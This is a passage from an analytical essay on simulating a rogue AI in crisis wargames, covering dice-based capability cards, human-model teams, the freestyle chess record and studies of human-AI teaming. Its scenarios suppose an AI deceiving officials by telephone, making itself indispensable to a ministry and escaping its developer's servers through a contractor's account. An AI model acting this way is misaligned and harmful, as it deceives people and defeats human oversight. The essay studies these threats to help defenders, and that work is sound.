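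The AI is more like the chess engine when it has few resources, as in a scenario where a rogue system is hiding on a few computers. The odds games show that skill can overcome a handicap that looked hopeless a few years ago, particularly when the opponents have little time. However, the engine still had the rest of its pieces, and nobody could change the rules. Leela's developers also had to train a network specially for odds games before it could play them so well, so a model that plans well from a strong position may not play well from a weak one.

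Even in chess, people have only a rough idea of what an advantage is worth. The traditional values are 3 pawns for a knight, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. After the Jerusalem games, the Leela Chess Zero project put the handicaps for starting without these pieces at about 3, 4 and 8, and argued that the traditional values apply to the end of the game, not the start. The value of voice imitation in a crisis game is harder to estimate, because nobody has thousands of crisis games to work from.

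A designer could roughly test whether extra dice let a weaker model stand in for a stronger one. The weaker model would play the AI role with more and more extra dice until it won as often as the stronger one did without any. Specialists could then compare the weaknesses each model exposed in the defenders' plans. If those weaknesses differed, the dice would have evened out the win rates without making the weaker model a good substitute.

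### When the card contains the conclusion

Critics can object that capability cards build in the threat the game is supposed to examine. If the designers give the AI three dice whenever it tries to persuade an official, it will win over most officials, and the players may conclude that AI systems are dangerously persuasive even though the game hasn't tested this. A facilitator who expects the AI to win but doesn't know how could also keep adding cards until it does.

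The designers' views can enter through the facilitator too. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues review 43 games of Intelligence Rising, run by three people who helped to create it. These facilitators acknowledge that they push the story in particular directions, both explicitly and implicitly. They also had to use a great deal of judgement on the spot, despite the game's scores and planned sequence of technologies.

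Supporters of cards can reply that a crisis game without them relies on the same kind of assumption, but one that is harder to see. If a facilitator approves every attempt to persuade an adviser, nobody knows what odds the AI had, whereas a participant who sees three dice on a card can object that this is too many and ask to see the game played with two. A written assumption can also be checked later and found wrong. The REAIM language card put "GPT 5" at level II and described it as weak in common sense, explanations and creativity. OpenAI released a model with that name in August 2025, so anyone can compare it with the card.

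Varying the number of dice can also show which conclusions depend on it. Suppose the AI needs to deceive three people in a row by telephone, and the company can introduce call-backs for one of them, which removes the extra dice from that attempt:

| Dice for each attempt | AI's chance without call-backs | AI's chance with one call-back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no card) | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 17% | 10% |
| 3 | 35% | 17% |

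The game shows that call-backs are worth having if the AI has any advantage on the telephone, though they still leave it a one-in-six chance of success if the advantage is large. The game can't determine which row is right, but if another precaution did better than call-backs in every row, the company could choose that precaution without knowing how persuasive the AI will be.

This reply works only for assumptions that somebody has written down. Varying the dice for a telephone call won't reveal an attack for which nobody wrote a card. Officials also couldn't play every combination, since five cards with three settings each make 243 versions of a game. Language models could play all the parts in most of them, and the designers could then bring people in for the few versions where a small change in a card had changed the winner.

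Measurements such as Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments can narrow the range of plausible dice counts for some abilities. For abilities that no existing system has, the number of dice is a guess, and players should know that before they draw lessons from losing.

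## Human strategists working with the model

Extra dice only make the stand-in's chosen action more likely to work, whereas an experienced strategist might help it choose a better one. The designer can have one or more people play the AI role together with the model, much as Snow Globe lets people and models share a team. How they divide the work matters, because a person who catches the model's worst mistakes can also reject its best ideas.

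### Who does what

If the model plans poorly over many months, people can set the strategy and leave the detail to the model. A strategist might decide that the AI should spend three rounds making itself indispensable to the finance ministry before it tries to leave its developer's servers. The model then picks the officials to approach, writes the messages and prepares a reply to each likely objection. This division of work fits what is known about the models' abilities, since they out-argued champion debaters in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments but tended to overreach in Payne's nuclear games.

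The model can instead propose plans for people to choose from. Their choice is meant to correct for the model's poor judgement of its own ideas, but they can't choose a plan the model never wrote, and they may fail to recognise a good one.

A lighter arrangement lets the model play and gives people a veto. In NSI's Arctic game, the model cited the wrong convention for an exclusion zone, and a maritime lawyer could have vetoed the zone. A veto removes factual errors and pointless moves with little effort, but it can't make a timid plan bolder. A strategist who vetoes whatever looks strange will also remove some moves that only a superior player would make. If people can repair a move as well as block it, they can keep a good idea that has one faulty step.

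When no single person knows enough, each expert can cover one field, such as network security or party politics, and make the final decisions within it. Somebody still has to settle conflicts between experts, such as when the security expert wants the AI to stay silent for a month but the political adviser wants it to lobby a minister today.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), which is about research teams, lists questions that people and AI systems should settle before they work together, including who has shown greater competence at each task and when to collect independent judgements before anyone confers. In a crisis game, the experts could write down their own plan before reading the model's, because once they have read the model's plan, they may think only of variations on it.

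### What the team has to beat

A team of experts and a model is worth using only if it plays better than its stronger member would alone. Suppose that, playing the AI, the experts would win 30% of their games alone, the model would win 40% alone, and together they win 36%. The model has improved the experts' play, but the designer would get better play from the model alone. Researchers call an improvement on the human alone "augmentation" and an improvement on both members "synergy". Even a team with synergy may fall far short of a superhuman AI.

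Synergy depends on choosing well when the members disagree. Suppose the experts and the model each propose a plan and the experts pick one. Let *h* be the chance that the experts' plan is good and *m* the chance that the model's is, and assume that the two are independent and the model is the better planner. The choice matters only when exactly one plan is good. To beat the model playing alone, the experts must then pick the good plan with a probability above

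threshold = *m*(1 − *h*) / [*m*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *m*)]

If *h* is 50% and *m* is 60%, the threshold is 60%, and experts who always picked correctly would raise the team's success rate to 80%. If *m* rises to 90%, the threshold also rises to 90%, and experts who always picked correctly would raise the success rate only to 95%. As the model improves, experts can add less to the team's success rate, and they must pick correctly more often to add anything.

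### Human-computer teams in chess

Chess players have teamed up with computers since 1998, when Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, each using a chess program of his choice. In a 2010 essay, Kasparov recalled that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. With computers, they drew 3–3. Kasparov thought the machines had cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics, because neither player had to worry about blunders. He won the five-minute playoff, which was too fast for the players to use their laptops. The Independent called the exercise futile and found decent chess only in that playoff.

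Two matches this short can't measure how much his lead shrank. They also compared one team with another, so they don't show whether either team was better than a computer alone.

A 2005 tournament on the chess site Playchess.com came closer to that test because it allowed any combination of people and computers. Teams of grandmasters and computers did well against machines playing alone, including Hydra, a chess supercomputer. When four teams were left, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) tentatively concluded that a grandmaster with a computer was the strongest chess player in the world.

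Four days later, two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the tournament. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their ratings as 1685 and 1398. They used three ordinary computers and beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov 2.5 to 1.5, although he had computers and a colleague rated above 2600. Some of the grandmasters in the tournament were rated about 1,000 points higher than the winners. Under the Elo formula, a player that far behind would be expected to score about one point in 300 games if neither side used computers.

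The winners described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually picked three or fewer candidate moves, either from their own experience or because the chess engines agreed on them. Each man investigated different lines, and then they compared the evaluations of two engines whose tendencies they knew well. Their main weakness was a lack of time in very complex positions.

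Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a good method could beat a strong player with a worse one. The final supports this only weakly, because three of its four games were draws. The amateurs won the other, and in that game they did overrule the move that nearly all their engines preferred. But they had already gained an advantage from an opening that Stephen had tried out in hundreds of practice games.

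Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023) provide better support in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*. They followed the same chess players through tournaments for humans, for human-computer teams and for engines that people had selected and tuned. In the tournaments with engines, results were predicted by skill at working with engines rather than by ordinary chess skill, and the two skills were unrelated or even negatively related. A designer should therefore choose strategists by how well they do in practice sessions with the model, since the most senior strategist may not be the best at working with it.

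Shoresh and Loewenstein, of the Hebrew University, write that human-machine teams outperformed both the best humans and the best machines in the freestyle chess tournaments of 2005 to 2008. But a 32-processor machine playing on its own finished first in the qualifying stage of the sixth tournament, which had 112 participants, according to ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007).

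Engines have since become so strong that people have little left to contribute. *The Age of the Centaur is Over* (2017), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution written after AlphaZero appeared that year, declared that the human added nothing to such a team. A later post, *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), explains that the human's usual job had been to choose which program to trust when programs disagreed, and that a program now makes that choice too. These posts are commentary and report no trial of teams against modern engines, but the threshold above supports their conclusion, since a person who overrules an engine that is almost always right has to be right even more reliably.

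As far as anyone has measured, language models don't have the kind of lead over people in crisis strategy that chess engines have in chess. A good strategist may therefore still improve on the model's decisions, as good human partners improved on chess engines' moves in 2005. In chess, people were able to do this for only a few years.

### Experiments on other tasks

Many researchers have tested human-AI teams outside chess. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in performance as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. On average, teams did better than humans alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the human or the AI did better alone.

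Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *AutoAnalysis* (2026) updates their earlier analysis and covers only generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. It draws on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. The table compares each team with its better member, so a negative number means the team did worse.

| Experiments | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
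| 2024 analysis, all tasks | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating something open-ended | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| Human better than the AI alone | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI better than the human alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| 2026 update, generative AI | −0.35 | −0.52 to −0.18 |

The human made the final decision in more than 95% of the teams in the 2024 analysis. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust the AI. In one experiment they cite, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and the AI with 73%, but together they reached only 69%. In the same set-up, people identified birds with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%.

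These results favour letting people set the strategy while the model writes the detail, because that resembles the open-ended tasks. Having people choose among the model's plans looks more like the tasks where teaming people with AI made performance worse. But only 34 of the 370 results came from open-ended tasks, and their average gain could be due to chance. The 2024 analysis found only three experiments of any kind that gave the human and the AI separate parts of a task, and their small gain could also be due to chance. In the 2026 update, splitting the work was associated with better results, though Vaccaro and colleagues caution that the experiments differed in other ways too.

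The update has other weaknesses. Only 171 of its 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers made small checks of that work. The update also excludes work that has not passed peer review, so it probably lags behind the newest models.

Two preprints from February 2026 report different results from combining human judgment with a language model's. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people and language models decided how much stock to order, with advice from a standard ordering algorithm. People who also saw a language model's recommendation scored about 10% higher than either people or the model working separately, whichever did better. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), which compared forecasts of how new ventures would do, combining the best human's predictions with the best model's gave no improvement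 on the model alone. But the researchers combined the forecasts afterwards, so the human and the model had no chance to interact.

A designer can apply the same lesson to each part of the AI role separately. The models already write more persuasive messages than most experts, so a strategist who edits those messages may well weaken them. The strategist is more likely to improve long-term planning, where the models have a weaker record.

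### A more skilled player as the AI

A human player can also represent a superior mind by being better than everyone else at the table. Kokotajlo proposed a game based on this idea, "Summon Greater Player", using the war game StarCraft as his example. Two to six players of similar skill start an ordinary match, but any of them can build a supercomputer and press a button on it to bring in a player of a higher skill level from the online pool.

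The new player starts with only the supercomputer and leaves the game if they ever have no supercomputer. The summoner can give them some troops and threaten to destroy the supercomputer if they misbehave. An "aligned" new player wins if the summoner wins, while an "unaligned" one wins only if everyone else loses. Only the new player knows which they are. The chance of getting an unaligned player is high, but the summoner can lower it by building research centres first. The new player can also build another supercomputer and summon an even better player.

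A crisis game could give the AI role to a much better strategist than the people playing the governments and companies. Those players would face plans they had not thought of, and no adjudicator would have to treat a mediocre plan as brilliant. In Yin and colleagues' test, elite strategists planned far better than average participants, so playing against one could be instructive. The strategist could still use a language model to write messages and run several negotiations at once.

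The superiority is only relative, though. An elite strategist can show officials what being outplayed is like, but can't produce a plan that no human would think of. Crisis games also lack rankings like StarCraft's for choosing a better player. A designer who recruits an experienced wargamer may get someone who mainly knows how to exploit the rules.

### Suggestions from a crowd

The experts at the Army War College suggested using many people instead of the one good person Kokotajlo would use. According to Breaking Defense, the side representing the AI would post the game board online and receive hundreds of suggestions for its next move, while the other side could discuss its moves only among its own members. The crowd would represent an AI's ability to consider a wider range of strategies.

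A large group is good at producing rare ideas, but a vote would tend to reject them. Suppose one person in a hundred would think of the winning plan. The chance that 200 independent suggestions include it is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. If the most common suggestion were chosen, the winning plan would get around 1% of the votes and lose to an obvious move. Somebody therefore has to read the suggestions and recognise the good one, which is the same problem that limits a model choosing among its own samples.

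The model can merge duplicates and summarise the rest, so that a strategist reads 20 distinct plans instead of 200 messages. People from different professions probably have more varied blind spots than copies of one model, but much of that variety will disappear if they paste the question into the same few chatbots.

It is also hard to gather suggestions from a crowd within a half-hour turn, and a defending player could look them up online. A closed group of volunteers, with a day or two between rounds, would avoid both problems. The volunteers should see only what the AI could know at that point, or they will plan around secrets it hasn't discovered.

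### What human help costs

If people must approve every plan, the AI can use only plans that people understand and believe in. Designers hoped to avoid that limit by using a model. A panel of strategists would also have as much reason as Adler to doubt its own plans.

Discussion also slows the AI's team, and speed is one of the few superhuman qualities that a language model already has. Kasparov recalled that he and Topalov had little time to consult their computers in León, even though neither had teammates to persuade. The facilitator can stop the game clock while the AI's team talks, but this also gives the people playing the governments more time to think, unless they must stop too.

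Human help makes a game much harder to repeat. Suppose the AI wins 50% of games when the model plays alone and 60% when strategists help. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), a researcher needs nearly 400 games of each kind to confirm the improvement. If models also play the other parts, software can run the games without strategists unattended, but the games with strategists would take them more than 1,500 hours at four hours a game. The strategists would also remember what had worked before, so the later games would not be comparable with the earlier ones.

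When human strategists and a model win as a team, it is unclear how much the model contributed. If the AI escapes through a contractor's account, for example, either the model or a human security expert may have suggested that route. The difference matters a great deal to anyone who cites the game as evidence of what language models can do. It matters little to a company looking for its own weaknesses, because a superhuman AI could presumably think of anything the expert did. The software should therefore save each of the model's original plans, every change to them, and the name of the person who made it. Specialists can later rate the original and revised plans without knowing which is which. That would show whether the strategists improved individual moves, though not how the game would have gone without them.

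### When the defenders have AI too

The León match suggests that when both sides get help, the weaker side can benefit more. Both players had computers, but Kasparov lost much of his advantage because the computers removed the tactical errors that had made Topalov lose games. In a crisis game, a model may similarly remind an inexperienced minister to check the company's backups, which the strategists on the AI's side would have remembered anyway.

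If crisis games had Elo ratings, giving the defenders AI assistants that cut the AI team's lead from 400 points to 100 would lower that team's expected score from about 0.91 to 0.64. Banning the assistants keeps the gap but makes the game less realistic, because real governments and companies would use AI in an emergency. Giving the defenders a weaker model than the one playing the rogue AI keeps some of the gap, but the designer should state how far ahead of everyone else's systems this assumes the rogue AI to be.

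If both sides use the same model, a defender can describe the situation to the assistant, ask what it would do in the AI's place, and perhaps get the stand-in's actual plan. A strategist who changes that plan makes the AI harder to predict, even if the new plan is no better.
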